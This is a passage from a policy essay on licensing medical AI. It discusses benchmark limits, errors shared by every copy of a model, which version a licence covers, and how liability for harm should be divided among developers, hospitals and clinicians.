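The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or try harder. The three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable and may be better at asking for what a patient has left out. So the figures shouldn't be read as estimates for today's products. But the study does show that an AI can score excellently on its own without measurably benefiting its users, and a licensing exam for a newer model would also fail to measure whether users benefit.

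The result is also relevant to the FDA's five approaches. For an AI that talks directly to patients, neither actors trained to play patients nor stored records can replace a study with ordinary users. The actors know which symptoms belong to the case, and the records contain what a professional thought worth writing down. An AI that reads X-rays depends much less on what patients say, so benchmarks can be more informative about it.

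In some respects, an AI is much easier to examine than a doctor. A resident may do a procedure only a few dozen times, but a developer can run an AI on tens of thousands of stored cases. Examiners can include emergencies that most doctors never see, and can present the same case 50 times, changing only the patient's age, sex or dialect, to see whether the advice changes when it shouldn't.

These advantages depend on having new questions with known answers. Innolitics warns that public test cases may already be in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly measures memory. Stored cases are also a weaker test of treatment advice, as with the insulin and sepsis systems.

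### One mistake in every copy

Suppose 1,000 patients have an unusual warning sign of a dangerous disease. If each doctor has a 10% chance of missing it, doctors will miss it in about 100 patients, and an independent second opinion would catch about 90 of those. Now suppose a single AI examines all 1,000 patients instead, and there is a 10% chance that it never learned the sign. The expected number of misses is still 100, but the AI will miss the sign in either none of the patients or all 1,000, and asking it again won't help.

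Licensing exists partly to keep out unsafe doctors, and it can tolerate some mistakes because each doctor treats a limited number of people. A board that wrongly licenses an AI could expose every patient the AI treats to unsafe care. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence from an AI than from a resident, and to gradually increase how many patients it treats, even after it is licensed.

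Competing products may also share a mistake if they are built on the same underlying model. A hospital that used a second product to check the first would get less protection than it expected, and a board that suspended one product would need to find out which others were affected. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, including known failures, which makers of medical products could then cite in their applications. These files would help regulators trace a shared fault, but a developer with something to hide would have little incentive to submit one.

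The same uniformity makes faults easier to correct. If an AI has never learned the warning sign, a few test cases will reveal the fault, and one update can correct every copy. Getting 1,000 doctors to change a habit can take years, and some never do. But until someone finds the fault, an AI is more dangerous than a doctor because every copy shares it.

### Which version holds the licence?

A doctor who passes an exam is much the same a month later, but an AI may not be, as the retrained sepsis model showed. Bressman and colleagues propose retesting the AI every year. If its developer updated it monthly, up to 11 new versions could treat patients between exams.

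The Cicero bill avoids the question by licensing the company, so the licence stays valid through any number of updates. It requires the company to keep a record of every version, including its instructions and internal settings, for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. The Cicero Institute adds that companies must report annually on performance and monitor for drift. But the duty to keep versions doesn't cover components the company can't access, and the bill gives general-purpose language models as an example. In many products, such a model will have made the decision. Investigators might then be unable to find out how the model responded at the time, even if they have the exact instructions the company gave it.

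The FDA's paper is stronger on this point. It suggests using the original benchmark results as a baseline and repeating the tests after a change. It also notes that a supplier may alter the underlying model even if the device maker changes nothing. Innolitics advises device makers to get contracts that fix the model version and guarantee notice of changes, and has proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes.

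A licence could reasonably name the version it covers, and each new version could be required to retake the exam before it treats anyone. A change control plan could allow minor updates after the exam alone, while a larger change would also return the AI to closer supervision. A system that learned every week could take the exam every week, but for treatment decisions, weekly exams would mainly catch gross errors.

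### Who pays when a licensed AI causes harm?

A medical board can suspend a doctor to protect patients, and the threat of suspension makes other doctors more careful. Revoking an AI's licence protects patients just as well, probably better, because every copy stops at once. But software has no career to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the people who build it, sell it and decide how to use it.

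Bressman and colleagues would divide liability by risk. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions, or where the AI's licence is restricted. Liability would shift to the developer as the AI gained autonomy, for example in lower-risk functions. This places liability on whoever is supposed to be making the decision, but the developer might pay least where its mistakes are most dangerous. Making the supervising doctors liable wouldn't reliably prevent the harm, because people tend to over-rely on automated advice and the developer is often the only party that can remove the fault.

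The Cicero bill puts responsibility on the licensed company and requires it to carry insurance, which is simpler for patients. But it also limits damages for pain and suffering while the licence is provisional, to encourage companies to enter the market. Patients would have to be told this before an autonomous AI treated them.

The cap on awards for pain and suffering, which applies when the AI's faults are least known, could change which faults a company finds worth fixing. Suppose a fault injures five retired patients a year, and each has $50,000 in medical costs and would be awarded $1 million for pain and suffering. The company expects to pay $5.25 million a year, so a $2 million repair is worthwhile. If the law caps each award for pain and suffering at $250,000, the company expects to pay only $1.5 million a year, and the repair costs more than the injuries over the first year.

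Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that patients may also struggle to find out who was responsible or to get the records they need, and that some AI vendors use contracts to protect themselves broadly. Doctronic's original terms of service, with their $200 cap, are an example of such a contract.

A fairer rule would make the developer liable for faults in the AI at every level of autonomy, and the hospital liable for using it outside its licence or giving reviewers too little time. Clinicians would be liable only for errors that a proper review should have caught. Developers can object that open-ended liability would keep useful systems off the market, which may be true for small companies. Compulsory insurance would address much of that objection without shifting the cost to injured patients. Insurers would also have a reason to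 check how the AI had been tested, because they would have to pay for every copy's mistakes.
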